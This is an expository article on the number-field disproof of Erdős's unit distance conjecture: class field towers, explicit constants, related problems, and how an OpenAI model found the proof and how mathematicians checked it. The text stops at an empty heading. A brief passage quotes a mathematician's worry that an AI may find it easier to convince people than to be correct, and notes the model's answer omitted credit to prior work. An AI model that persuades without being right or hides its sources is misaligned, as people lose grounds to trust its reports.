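Let p be a prime that doesn't ramify in a Galois extension L of Q, and let P be a prime ideal above p. Exactly one element of the Galois group, called the Frobenius element at P, sends every x in the ring of integers to x^p modulo P. In Q(i), for example, (a + bi)³ leaves the same remainder as a − bi modulo 3, so the Frobenius element at 3 is complex conjugation. For 5 it is the identity, since (a + bi)⁵ leaves the same remainder as a + bi modulo 2 + i. In general, p splits completely in L exactly when its Frobenius element is the identity. Choosing another ideal P above p replaces the element by a conjugate, which doesn't affect this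 test.

A prime p outside T also has a Frobenius element in the large group G. Adding the relation that this element equals 1 gives a quotient of G whose finite quotients are the Galois groups of exactly those fields L in which p splits completely. If this quotient is still infinite, these fields have unbounded degree.

The extra relation raises r by at most 1, and its effect on d depends on p. If p already splits completely in L_T, its Frobenius element has no effect on L_T, and d stays the same. Otherwise the element can serve as one of the generators, and setting it to 1 lowers d by 1 without raising r. In our example this would leave d = 4 and r ≤ 5. The theorem would no longer apply, because the bound 5 exceeds d²/4 = 4. So p has to split completely in L_T. For later use, p should also satisfy p ≡ 1 (mod 4), so that it splits in Q(i).

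For s such primes the condition becomes d + s ≤ d²/4. With six primes in T, as here, one prime can split. With seven primes in T, including one congruent to 3 modulo 4, d is 6 and three primes can split. With nine primes in T, eight can split, and with thirteen, 24 can. The number of split primes can therefore grow like the square of the number of ramified ones. OpenAI used this quadratic growth in its first proof, with towers of 3-power degree. Sawin later used a larger T with a looser splitting condition.

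### The example with 101

Alon and colleagues take p = 101. Since 101 ≡ 1 (mod 4), quadratic reciprocity implies that an odd prime q is a square modulo 101 exactly when 101 is a square modulo q.

| q | 101 modulo q | Is it a square modulo q? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 1 | yes, 1² |
| 7 | 3 | no |
| 11 | 2 | no |
| 13 | 10 | yes, 6² |
| 17 | 16 | yes, 4² |

Modulo 101, the numbers 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 are the squares of 45, 35, 44, 18 and 29, respectively. The numbers 3, 7 and 11 are not squares modulo 101, but 21 = 3·7 and 33 = 3·11 are, because the product of two non-squares modulo a prime is a square. Therefore 101 splits in each of the five quadratic fields that generate L_T, and hence completely in L_T. It also splits in Q(i), since 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i).

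The primes that split completely in L_T(i), which has degree 64, have density 1/64, and the smallest is 101. Every smaller prime congruent to 1 modulo 4 is a non-square modulo at least one of 5, 13 and 17. For example, 29 is a square modulo 5 and 13 but not modulo 17.

Setting the Frobenius element of 101 to 1 leaves d = 5 and gives r ≤ 6, which is below 25/4 = 6.25, so the quotient is still infinite by the Golod–Shafarevich theorem. Since the quotient is a pro-2 group, we can choose a chain of totally real fields L of degree 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 101 splits completely in all of them.

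The abelian fields in this tower have degree at most 1,024, because they all lie in the cyclotomic field of 255,255th roots of unity. Every field of degree 2,048 or more therefore has a non-abelian Galois group. The proof does not include a defining polynomial for any of these fields.

Adjoining i to L gives the CM field K. The discriminants of L and Q(i) have no common factor, so the root discriminant of K is exactly twice that of L. It is therefore less than

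ρ = 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510.

Each prime in T has ramification index 2 in L_T, so the root discriminant of L_T is √255255, or about 505, and adjoining i raises it to about 1,010. Root discriminants never fall when we enlarge a field, so every larger field in the tower has root discriminant between 1,010 and 510,510.

If every prime in T were congruent to 1 mod 4, d would equal the number of primes in T, so five primes would be enough. But the five smallest such primes are 5, 13, 17, 29 and 37, with product 1,185,665, so ρ would be more than four times as large.

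### Smaller root discriminants, codes and sphere packings

Number theorists were looking for infinite towers with small root discriminants long before 2026. Jacques Martinet published two in 1978, one of totally real fields and one of fields with no real embeddings. Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire improved both, and J. Martin improved the totally real one in a thesis. Hajir and colleagues list these records, along with their own and the lower bounds that follow from the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

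| Source of the tower | No real embeddings | Totally real |
|---|---|---|
| Martinet, 1978 | 92.37 | 1,058.57 |
| Hajir and Maire, 2002 | 82.10 | 954.29 |
| Martin, 2006 | – | 913.49 |
| Hajir and colleagues | 78.43 | 857.57 |
| Lower bound for any infinite tower | 44.76 | 215.33 |

The value 510,510 is therefore far from the smallest possible. Adjoining i at most doubles a root discriminant, so the totally real record would give a ρ of about 1,715. But that tower starts from a field of degree 12, where a completely split prime has 12 prime ideals above it and can add as many as 12 relations. The tower has d = 9 and r ≤ 20, just below 81/4 = 20.25, which leaves no room for another relation of the ordinary kind. Starting from Q gives larger root discriminants, but each split prime adds only one relation.

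Such towers had earlier been used to construct codes and sphere packings. Alon and colleagues trace the codes to Hendrik Lenstra, who built them from infinite class field towers in 1986, and the sphere packings to Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman, who built them from the lattices of these fields in 1987.

A bounded root discriminant helps with packings because it limits the volume per lattice point. The f absolute values of a non-zero element of the ring of integers have a product of at least 1, so the sum of their squares is at least f. Every non-zero vector of the Minkowski lattice therefore has length at least √f, and balls of radius √f/2 around the lattice points don't overlap. The volume per lattice point is at most (ρ/2)^f. By Stirling's formula, the balls fill at least about (4.27/ρ)^f of space, up to a factor of order 1/√f. With ρ fixed, this fraction shrinks only exponentially with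 the dimension, whereas for the lattice of points with integer coordinates it shrinks faster than any exponential.

Both applications need many dimensions from the start. The unit distance problem is about the plane, so there was less reason to think of using these towers.

### Infinitely many split primes

In 1983 Yasutaka Ihara studied how many primes can split completely in an infinite unramified extension. It remained open whether infinitely many primes could split completely when the root discriminant is bounded. Hajir and colleagues showed that they can, by counting relations more carefully.

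The count depends on the depth of each relation, which is the length of the shortest words in its equation. In the group algebra, x² = 1 becomes u² = 0, which has depth 2, and x⁴ = 1 becomes u⁴ = 0, which has depth 4. A relation of depth k contributes t^k to the Golod–Shafarevich polynomial instead of t², so deeper relations contribute less because t is less than 1.

The record tower without real embeddings shows how limiting ramification keeps the root discriminant low. It starts from a field of degree 12 with root discriminant below 68.37 and lets a prime ideal of norm 9 ramify. This gives d = 7 and r ≤ 12, just below d²/4 = 12.25. The construction then adds the relation that the fourth power of the element generating the ramification is 1. An ordinary relation would have raised the bound on r to 13, above 12.25. This one has depth at least 4 and adds at most t⁴, so the polynomial 1 − 7t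 + 12t² + t⁴ is still negative at t = 7/24. The relation also limits the ramification index to at most 4, so the root discriminant rises by a factor of at most 9^(1/16), or about 1.147.

For split primes, we choose Frobenius elements of greater and greater depth. In our example, before we require any prime to split, d = 5 and r ≤ 5, and the polynomial 1 − 5t + 5t² equals −1/4 at t = 1/2. Now take infinitely many primes whose Frobenius elements have depths of at least 4, 5, 6 and so on. Setting all of these elements to 1 adds at most

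1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/8,

so the total is still at most −1/8 and the group is still infinite. The required primes exist by Chebotarev's density theorem. For any k, the elements of G of depth at least k are the symmetries that leave a certain finite extension F of Q unchanged. The theorem says that infinitely many primes split completely in F, and the Frobenius elements of those primes have depth at least k. To get primes that also leave remainder 1 on division by 4, Alon and colleagues apply the theorem to F(i) instead.

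The completely split primes must be very sparse. By Ihara's estimate under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the sum of (log p)/√p over these primes converges when the root discriminant is bounded, so at most about √X·log X of them lie below X. The construction also does not control how large the smallest ones are, whereas with a single prime of depth 2 we could choose 101.

The unit distance proof needs only one split prime, or finitely many, so the result of Hajir and colleagues is more than enough. With infinitely many split primes, we can use as many as we like without changing ρ. The model's first proof instead let ρ and the number of split primes grow together, which Alon and colleagues call "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. They also say that the towers are not the new part of the argument. OpenAI's paper credits Hajir and Maire for the method of building the tower, and Hajir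 and colleagues for developing the step that sets Frobenius elements to 1.

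## The complete proof with explicit numbers

The simplified proof by Alon and colleagues combines the lattice lemma, the pigeonhole lemma and the tower of fields. Each has its own constants, and the exponent stays above 1 only if none of them depends on the degree f. We therefore fix all the constants before letting f grow.

### Fixing the constants

We start with T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17}, the set of odd primes that may ramify. T determines the bound ρ = 2·3·5·7·11·13·17 = 510,510 on the root discriminants of the CM fields K = L(i). We choose the prime p = 101 after T because it must split completely in L_T, which depends on T. The tower gives totally real fields L of degree f = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 101 splits completely in every K.

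Next we choose the power k. Since h(K) ≤ |Disc K| < ρ^(2f), the pigeonhole lemma gives at least a^f numbers of absolute value 1, where

a = (k + 1)/ρ².

All of them have the common denominator D = 101^(2k), so we use the lattice of all x/D with x in the ring of integers of K. Its separation is δ = 101^(−2k), and we can take v = ρ/2.

The lattice lemma requires a > 36v/π. With these values the condition reads (k + 1)/ρ² > 18ρ/π, or

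k + 1 > 18ρ³/π.

Alon and colleagues choose the smallest k that works, so k + 1 is 18ρ³/π rounded up. Because π is irrational, k + 1 is strictly greater than 18ρ³/π. Two of the three factors of ρ in this expression come from the class number, and the third comes from the volume per lattice point.

| Quantity | Value | Determined by |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 510,510 | T |
| v | 255,255 | ρ |
| p | 101 | T |
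| k + 1 | 762,316,628,416,213,962 | ρ |
| a | about 2,925,006.84 | k and ρ |
| D = 1/δ | 101^(2k), a number with about 3·10^18 digits | p and k |
| R | 2 | free choice |

The condition on k does not involve the prime 101, so another prime that splits completely in all the fields would work with the same k and change only D and δ. After reading the model's proof, which used many primes, Sawin suggested using a single prime with a large k.

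### Letting the degree grow

For each field in the tower, the lattice lemma now gives a planar set P with

|P| ≤ M^f and 2ν(P) ≥ N^f,

where M = 36·101^(4k) and N = M·(k + 1)π/(18ρ³). Our choice of k makes N larger than M. Neither number depends on f, so

log(2ν(P)) / log|P| ≥ log N / log M = 1 + log(aπ/(36v)) / log(36/δ²).

As in the general lattice argument, any exponent gain ε slightly below the last term works for all large f, which proves the theorem.

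To evaluate the last term, we need 18ρ³/π to more than 18 digits. It is 762,316,628,416,213,961.33, so rounding up adds about 0.67. Relative to the whole number this is an increase of 8.8·10^(−19), which is also the value of the numerator log(aπ/(36v)). The denominator is log 36 + 4k·log 101, or about 1.41·10^19. Dividing gives the published exponent,

1 + 6.24·10^(−38).

### Why the gain is so small

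The numerator is almost zero because k is the smallest value that works. The number a exceeds the threshold 36v/π by only about 2.6·10^(−12), entirely because of rounding up. If 18ρ³/π had been just below an integer, the same proof would have given a much smaller gain. The figure 6.24·10^(−38) is therefore a poor measure of how many unit distances these fields can produce.

A larger k increases both the numerator and the denominator. If k + 1 is c times 18ρ³/π, the numerator is log c and the denominator is about c·1.41·10^19. The gain is then proportional to (log c)/c, which is largest at c = e ≈ 2.718.

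| k + 1 | Numerator | Denominator | Gain ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18ρ³/π, rounded up | 8.8·10^(−19) | 1.41·10^19 | 6.24·10^(−38) |
| one more than that | 2.2·10^(−18) | 1.41·10^19 | 1.56·10^(−37) |
| 2 times 18ρ³/π | 0.69 | 2.81·10^19 | 2.46·10^(−20) |
| e times 18ρ³/π | 1 | 3.83·10^19 | 2.61·10^(−20) |
| 10 times 18ρ³/π | 2.30 | 1.41·10^20 | 1.64·10^(−20) |

Adding 1 to k multiplies the gain by 2.5. Making k + 1 about e times larger, with the same fields and the same prime, multiplies the gain by about 4·10^17.

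At the best k, the remaining gain is approximately π/(72e·ρ³·log p), which is small because of the denominator. Replacing p = 101 with a split prime near a million would only divide the gain by 3, whereas halving ρ would multiply it by 8.

We can avoid one factor of ρ even with these fields. It enters through the lattice lemma, which separately bounds the number of unit distances from below and the number of points from above. Sawin instead uses random shifts to bound the ratio of unit distances to points directly. If we do the same and write q for the fraction of a disc of radius R that overlaps a copy shifted by 1, we only need a > 1/q. Then k + 1 only has to exceed ρ²/q. With R = 100 and k near e·ρ², or about 7·10^11, the gain rises to about 7.6·10^(−14). Sawin's gain of 0.014 also required different fields and a better bound for the class group.

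### How large the sets are

With the published constants, the upper bound M^f on the number of points is about 10^(6·10^18·f). This is roughly the right size on a logarithmic scale, because |P| is at least N^(f/2), which has half as many digits. Even for f = 2, the number of points has more than 6·10^18 digits and would take over 6 exabytes to store at one byte per digit. All of these points lie in a disc of radius 2, so a picture of the construction can only be schematic or show a small field such as Q(i, √3) instead of the fields used in the proof.

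The guaranteed average number of neighbours per point is (N/M)^f. For comparison, a long row of equally spaced points has an average of about 2. The guaranteed average first exceeds 2 at f = 2^60, when the bound on the number of points is about 10^(7·10^36). Doubling it after that requires multiplying the number of points by about 10^(5·10^36).

The actual numbers of neighbours are much larger than the guaranteed ones. For f = 2, the guaranteed average is barely above 1, but comparing averages for the same lattice and window shows that some shift has an average of at least (aq)², with q about 0.685, which is about 4·10^12 neighbours per point. So the very slow start is mostly a result of the estimates.

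### Removing one ingredient at a time

The proof uses a growing degree, a split prime and a bounded root discriminant. We can see what each contributes by dropping it and keeping the other two as far as possible.

If the degree is fixed and k grows, the average number of neighbours is at least a constant times k^f. Since log n is at most about 4fk·log p, this guarantees only on the order of (log n)^f neighbours. For f = 1 that is no better than what subset sums of general unit vectors give. Using more and more primes instead of higher powers recovers Erdős's bound, with the same constant log 2 for every fixed field. In both cases the exponent tends to 1.

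Now keep the tower but no longer require 101 to split completely. As Sawin points out, the fields in a tower need not have many prime ideals of small norm, because the inertia degree of a small prime may be large. The inertia degree m of p is the number for which the prime ideals of L above p have norm p^m. If p does not ramify and L is a Galois extension of Q, there are f/m such ideals. Suppose they all split in K. Then the pigeonhole lemma compares (k + 1)^(f/m) ideals, and a becomes (k + 1)^(1/m)/ρ². The condition on k changes to

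k + 1 > (18ρ³/π)^m.

For m = 2 the right-hand side is about 5.8·10^35, which is independent of f. So the proof works whenever m stays bounded, and complete splitting is convenient but not necessary. Sawin uses this to include small primes with m = 2. But if m tends to infinity with f, k must grow too, and the exponent can fall back to 1.

If the root discriminant ρ is unbounded and we use powers of one prime, k again has to grow with f, at least as fast as ρ³. If we instead use t different completely split primes, each with exponent 1, then a is at least 2^t/ρ², so t only has to be about 3·log₂ρ, which is much smaller than ρ³ as ρ grows. For fields generated by i and many square roots, the one-prime version guarantees fewer unit distances than Erdős's grid. With many primes, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* shows that the same fields give n^(1+c/log log log n) unit distances,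 so the exponent still tends to 1.

The class group, by contrast, can be removed without losing the result. Lee and colleagues fix several primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and use totally real fields of growing degree f in which they all split completely. Modulo a prime ideal above one of these primes, −1 has a square root ι, so

x² + y² = (x + ιy)(x − ιy).

A random element of the ring is divisible by a prime ideal of norm p with probability 1/p. For the squared distance x² + y², the probability is about 2/p, because either factor may be divisible. With s primes there are sf ideals, so squared distances are divisible by all of them about 2^(sf) times as often as random elements. These squared distances are therefore concentrated on fewer values, so some values must occur unusually often. The losses are at most a power of the discriminant, and the bound on the root discriminant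 does not depend on s. A large enough s therefore outweighs the losses, without counting ideal classes. Growing degree, bounded root discriminant and fixed split primes are still essential in this version.

### Why distinct distances are different

In his part of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explains why the natural construction from such number fields runs into difficulties in the related problem of finding n points with as few different distances as possible. Erdős's grid has on the order of n/√(log n) different distances, and Guth and Katz's lower bound is of order n/log n. As *Erdős unit distance exponent* notes, this fixes the exponent at 1, so a new construction could improve on the grid by at most a factor of order √(log n).

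Take all elements of the ring of integers of K = L(i) whose absolute value is at most R under every embedding. In the tower, the covolume of this ring equals the discriminant Δ of L, so we expect about (πR²)^f/Δ points. The squared distance between two of them is an element of L's ring of integers whose value under every embedding lies between 0 and 4R². There are about (4R²)^f/√Δ such elements, so the possible squared distances outnumber the points by a factor of

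(4/π)^f · √Δ.

For the grid, this factor is 4/π, or about 1.27. In the tower, any L that contains L_T has root discriminant at least 505, so the factor is at least 28.6^f.

Not all of these elements are squared distances. A prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 cannot divide a sum of two squares of ordinary integers an odd number of times. This is why the grid has only n/√(log n) distances rather than a constant times n. Likewise, a prime ideal P that stays prime in K cannot divide a squared distance in L an odd number of times. The proportion of elements that meet this condition for P is 1/(1 + 1/N(P)), where N(P) is the norm of P. So each such ideal reduces the number of distances by a factor of 1 + 1/N(P). This factor is 4/3 for norm 3, 8/7 for norm 7, and less than 1.01 for norms above 100.

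If an ordinary prime p splits completely in L and the ideals above it stay prime in K, the f ideals above p together contribute a factor of (1 + 1/p)^f. The product of 1 + 1/p over all usable primes must therefore exceed 28.6 to outweigh 28.6^f. Over all primes below X, this product is about 1.08·log X, so even if we could use every prime, we would need those up to about 3·10^11.

Making so many primes split completely would increase the discriminant far more than the saving justifies. The number of split primes grows like the square of the number of ramified primes, so splitting all of the roughly X/log X primes below X takes on the order of √(X/log X) ramified primes. The root discriminant then grows at least exponentially in √(X/log X), while the saving per degree grows only like log X. Towers with infinitely many split primes and bounded root discriminant don't avoid this problem. Assuming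 the generalised Riemann hypothesis, Ihara's estimate implies that their split primes are so sparse that the product of 1 + 1/p over them is also bounded.

For unit distances, the prime 101 contributes a factor of (k + 1)^f to the number of ideals, and we can make k as large as we like. The only drawback is a larger denominator D, which reduces the exponent gain but does not affect the condition on a. In the distinct distances problem, a prime contributes a fixed factor close to 1, and no parameter like k can increase it.

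Guth and Katz's theorem implies that this obstacle cannot be overcome along a tower with R fixed. Along such a tower, the number n of points is at most exponential in f, so saving a fixed factor for each degree would leave at most n^(1−ε) distinct distances, which the theorem rules out.

### Unit distances in three dimensions

In three-dimensional space, the integer lattice already gives many more unit distances. A ball of radius n^(1/3) contains on the order of n lattice points, and their squared distances are integers at most a constant times n^(2/3). There are about n² pairs, so some distance must occur on the order of n^(4/3) times.

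A good choice of distance adds a factor of log log n. The number of ways to write m as a sum of three squares is √m times a bounded factor times L(1, χ), a value of an L-function that depends on m. This value is an infinite product over the primes p. The factor for p is 1/(1 − 1/p) if p splits in a certain quadratic field and 1/(1 + 1/p) if it stays prime there. Arnold Walfisz showed that the product is at least a constant times log log m for infinitely many m.

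To generalise the lattice, Sawin takes a totally real field L of degree f and a positive definite quadratic form Q in three variables over its ring of integers. The triples of ring elements can then be mapped into three-dimensional space so that Q gives their squared lengths. If we ignore factors that are exponential in f but do not depend on L, a typical distance among these points occurs less than n^(4/3) times. The shortfall is a factor of

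N(Δ_Q)^(1/3) · √Δ,

where Δ_Q is the discriminant of the form Q. To make up for it, L(1, χ) would have to be larger than this factor. But L(1, χ) is again a product of factors close to 1, now over the prime ideals of L. A split ideal of small norm contributes roughly 1 + 1/N(P), as in the distinct distances problem. Sawin considers the situation worse here, because the ideals that stay prime make the product smaller.

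This obstructs one approach but does not prove that 4/3 is the right exponent in three dimensions. The exponent for distinct distances in space is now known to be 2/3. Tidor, Yu and Zakharov (2026), in *The Erdős distinct distances problem in ℝ³*, proved that n points determine at least n^(2/3−o(1)) different distances, improving the previous best exponent of 3/5. The integer lattice has on the order of n^(2/3) distances, so no other set can have fewer by a fixed power of n.

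If no distance in space could occur more than n^(4/3+o(1)) times, the theorem of Tidor and colleagues would follow by counting pairs. Their theorem does not imply this bound, just as Guth and Katz's theorem did not imply the unit distance conjecture in the plane.

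## The model's original proof, how it was found and how it was checked

Mathematicians simplified the model's original proof into the one that uses the single prime 101. Both proofs use the same projection to the plane and the same pigeonhole step, but the model's proof takes its fields from a different tower and uses many split primes, each to the first power, instead of one prime to a high power. OpenAI's paper reproduces the model's answer verbatim and then explains it.

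### A tower over a cubic field

Let m be the product of ℓ distinct primes, each congruent to 1 modulo 3. For each prime p dividing m, the cyclotomic field of p-th roots of unity contains exactly one subfield of degree 3. These ℓ cubic fields are totally real and together generate a field M of degree 3^ℓ. The tower starts from a cubic field F inside M in which all ℓ primes ramify.

By the conductor–discriminant formula, F has discriminant m² and M has discriminant m^(2·3^(ℓ−1)). Both root discriminants are therefore m^(2/3), so no prime ideal of F ramifies in M. For example, with the primes 7 and 13, F has discriminant 91² and M, which has degree 9, has discriminant 91⁶, so both root discriminants are about 20.2.

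Let G be the Galois group of the largest unramified extension of F that we can build from Galois extensions of 3-power degree, and let d and r be the minimal numbers of generators and relations of G. M alone forces d ≥ ℓ − 1, and by Shafarevich's bound, r exceeds d by at most a constant. By the Golod–Shafarevich criterion, G is therefore infinite once ℓ is large.

Since nothing ramifies above F, all fields in this tower have the same root discriminant. They are also totally real, because if one of them had a complex embedding, complex conjugation would give an element of order 2 in a group whose order is a power of 3.

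The t further primes that must split in the whole tower come from the primes that split completely in E(i), where E is the largest field in the tower whose Galois group over F is commutative and contains only elements of order 1 or 3. E therefore has the role that L_T had over the rationals. Each chosen prime has three prime ideals above it in F, so it adds three relations instead of one. With t = (ℓ−1)²/100, rounded down, the total number of relations is at most d + 3d²/100 plus a constant, which is below d²/4 for large ℓ.

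### Why the split primes outweigh the class number

Let L be a field of degree f in this tower and K = L(i). The t split primes give 2^(tf) ideals to compare. The root discriminant of K is at most 2·m^(2/3), and the bound h(K) ≤ |Disc K| then allows at most (4·m^(4/3))^f classes. OpenAI compares averages over random shifts, which works for any a above 1, so the proof only needs

2^t > 4·m^(4/3).

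If we use the smallest suitable primes for m, log m grows like ℓ·log ℓ, while t grows like ℓ², so any large enough ℓ satisfies the condition. t can grow quadratically because the tower itself uses only about d relations, while the criterion allows d²/4.

| Ramified primes ℓ | Split primes t | What t must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | about 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 9,980 | about 17,000 |
| 10,000 | 999,800 | about 220,000 |

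The two sides are equal at roughly ℓ = 1,800. OpenAI's paper gives no such threshold, because its bound on the class number contains an unspecified constant.

The original proof gives no explicit exponent. Chebotarev's theorem guarantees that suitable split primes exist, but the proof doesn't bound their size. Their density is 1/(2·3^(d+1)), which for ℓ = 3,600 suggests primes of at least 1,700 digits. The proof needs about 130,000 of them. If they are about as large as their density suggests, OpenAI's formula gives an exponent gain of a few millionths. This is far larger than the 6.24·10^(−38) of the simplified proof, or the 7.6·10^(−14) that the prime 101 gives with the comparison of averages, because the denominator in OpenAI's formula is much smaller.

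Alon and colleagues use Sawin's idea of a single prime. They also replace the 3-power tower over F with a 2-power tower over the rationals, which they find simpler to write down. The model had already worked out a proof with 2-power towers before it switched to 3-power towers.

### The route in the published reasoning

OpenAI's 125-page record of the reasoning is, in its own words, a "rewritten summary". It shows which ideas came up and in what order, but because it isn't a transcript, it is weak evidence of the model's wording or of how much effort each idea took.

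The record begins with the quantifiers in Erdős's sharper conjecture that u(n) ≤ n^(1+C/log log n) for some fixed C and all large n. The known upper bound n^(4/3) doesn't prove it, because 1 + C/log log n eventually drops below 4/3 for any fixed C. For the same reason, a lower bound of n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ > 0 would refute it.

The model alternated between trying to prove the conjecture and trying to disprove it. Its attempts at an upper bound used incidence geometry, rigidity, Fourier analysis and the relations among unit vectors around cycles in the graph of unit distances. Some of these attempts got no further than an exponent of 3/2 or 4/3, and the others needed a classification of arbitrary sets of unit vectors that the model didn't have.

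One remark from this stage proved useful. If certain pairs of points in a finite set are at distance 1, the coordinates of the set solve a system of polynomial equations with rational coefficients, together with conditions that keep the points distinct. Any such system with a real solution also has one in real algebraic numbers. So for every n, some best possible set has all its coordinates in a number field. The argument gives no useful bound on the degree of that field, which could be enormous. The model wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" after treating this first as an obstacle to proving an upper bound and then as a possible source of counterexamples.

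The model's first serious attempt with number fields used units in a quadratic extension of a totally real field of degree g, where the extension has one conjugate pair of complex embeddings and all its other embeddings are real. Units whose product with their conjugate over the smaller field is 1 have absolute value 1 under the complex embeddings, and g − 1 of them are independent. The root of x⁴ − x³ − x² − x + 1 on the unit circle is a unit of this kind, with g = 2. As g grows, products of these independent units could supply enough unit vectors to refute the conjecture, provided that many of the units are small under the real embeddings. The model found no theorem that guarantees this. A class field tower doesn't help, because every complex embedding of the base field extends to several complex embeddings of the fields above it.

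The decisive passage, on page 39, begins "Suppose optimistically that" and describes a hypothetical CM field of high degree in which one fixed prime splits completely into principal ideals. The resulting exponent gain would not shrink as the degree grows. This contradicted the upper bound for very small primes, so the model then looked for what the calculation had left out.

The first difficulty was obtaining principal ideals. The pigeonhole principle gives a large class of ideals, but these ideals need not be principal. The model considered quotients of two ideals in the same class and rejected them because a generator α of such a quotient need not have absolute value 1. It only later used α/ᾱ instead, as in the final proof.

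The model took longer to deal with the class number. Some standard estimates for it contain a factor that grows like f^f, which no fixed number of split primes could outweigh. The model first avoided this factor with a sharper analytic estimate and a lower bound for the regulator, which measures the volume per unit on a logarithmic scale. It then found the more elementary argument from Minkowski's theorem that appears in the answer.

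Another problem was the order in which to choose the primes. Suppose we fix the t split primes first and then look for about √t ramified primes that are squares modulo all of them. The obvious way is to impose congruences modulo the product of the split primes, whose logarithm is at least of order t·log t. Each ramified prime may then be about as large as a power of this product, so the logarithm of the discriminant is of order t^(3/2)·log t, which outweighs the t·log 2 gained from the ideals. The order is reversed around page 56 of the record. If we choose the ramified primes first, the split primes may be enormous, but they affect only the denominator and not the discriminant.

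From about page 59, the model had a proof that used 2-power towers over real quadratic fields, and it switched to the prime 3 only on page 119. Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear, but point to a line about "nuisances" in 2-power towers. The published record describes one of these. In a 2-power tower, an extension that is unramified at all prime ideals can still turn a real embedding into a complex one, so the proof has to exclude this separately and use a finer version of the class group. This cannot happen when the degrees are powers of 3.

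Several of the nine mathematicians draw conclusions about the model from its reasoning. Arul Shankar notes that most of the reasoning looks for a counterexample, which he takes as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. Gowers sees no obvious sign that the model searches less efficiently than people do, but accepts that each written step could have much more thinking behind it. OpenAI's record of the reasoning could not settle these questions even if it had not been rewritten.

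### From the prompt to a checked proof

According to OpenAI's announcement, the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a system for searching through proof strategies. An AI wrote the prompt, which required a full proof or disproof of the sharper conjecture, ruled out partial progress, and didn't indicate which answer was correct.

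An AI grading pipeline then reported high confidence that the answer was right. People at OpenAI examined it closely only after that. The model produced the mathematical argument in one shot, as Alon and colleagues put it, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The published paper contains both the model's original answer, which is about three pages long, and a longer version that people edited.

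OpenAI also measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing time. The announcement shows the results in a chart but gives no figures in the text. It also doesn't say how many Erdős problems were in the collection or how many of them the model failed to solve. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, warns that a single success hides all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and that it may be easier for an AI to convince people than to be correct.

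The checking was thorough. OpenAI sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including several number theorists. It asked Daniel Litt because he was familiar with Golod–Shafarevich towers, and he says it didn't take him long to be convinced. The strongest evidence is that Alon and colleagues wrote a complete proof of their own, with a different tower and different constants. An error confined to the cubic field or the choice of t would not affect their version. Victor Wang, also one of the nine, thinks the short final argument made checking easier and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

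A proof assistant such as Lean can check every logical step of a proof, but only once the theorem has been stated exactly. Morrison gives such a statement as an evaluation problem in Lean. It uses Lean's Euclidean plane, because Lean's ordinary product of two real lines measures length by the larger of |x| and |y|. The unit "circle" would then be a square, and the theorem would be almost trivial. Lean doesn't check the accompanying comments, which attribute the related conjecture about equidistant neighbours to Erdős and Falconer, although Erdős's coauthor was Peter Fishburn.

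Morrison's page gives a formal statement but not yet a formal proof. Formalizing OpenAI's proof in Lean would require formal versions of Chebotarev's theorem, Shafarevich's bound on relations and the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, as well as the much easier geometry. A separate Lean proof formalizes a weaker disproof that avoids the towers.

### How hard the proof was to find

Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert could try every possible hint of k bits, so the measure has to grow roughly like 2^k, plus the time needed to work out the proof from the hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is only one bit, but a surprising one, since nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true. The second would be to generalise the known construction,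 and the third would be Sawin's advice to let the degree grow while the norms of the prime ideals stay bounded.

Gowers guesses that this series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances. When he first heard the news, he mistakenly thought the conjecture had been proved, and he spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved that the result was a counterexample, because it seemed possible to find one without a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* takes a similar view in its title.

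Wood goes further and believes that if the same experts had gathered a month earlier and spent as much time looking for a counterexample as they later spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. The experts in this scenario would already have had Gowers's first hint, and the choice of number theorists would have given them much of the second.

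Jacob Tsimerman searched in number fields at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, without success. His failure indicates that the third hint matters more than Wood's account allows, though it doesn't refute Wood, because Tsimerman worked on the problem only briefly. Letting the degree grow raises many questions at once, such as how large the primes and the window should be and how much splitting to require, and Sawin's calculation for fixed fields gives no reason to try it. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an advantage in such situations because they can explore for longer without being overwhelmed.

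Thomas Bloom thinks the counterexample took so long to find because it required an unlikely combination in one person. They had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields could help, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the required towers exist. Litt worries that specialisation may therefore have caused mathematicians to miss some good results. Bloom also expects some geometers to be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed new geometric tools, and the counterexample provides none.

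Wood's other concern is credit. The model's answer names standard theorems but has no references. OpenAI's edited version adds a reference list but still omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Wood writes that if a person had left out such closely related work, we would assume that they had found the ideas independently. We can't assume this of a model that is in some sense "familiar" with all of the earlier literature. For the towers, the published record makes independence unlikely, since it names constructions by Hajir and Maire. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they published their papers, expected an AI company to use that work to obtain a headline result, possibly with large financial consequences.

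## Larger exponents and the point where the construction overtakes the grid

Sawin raised the exponent gain ε from 6.24·10^(−38) in the simplified proof to 0.014114 by tightening every step of the argument. The upper bound n^(4/3) limits the gain to 1/3, which is about 24 times Sawin's value. Within a week, others had more than doubled his value, first by choosing better parameters and then by changing the proof.

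### A formula for the gain

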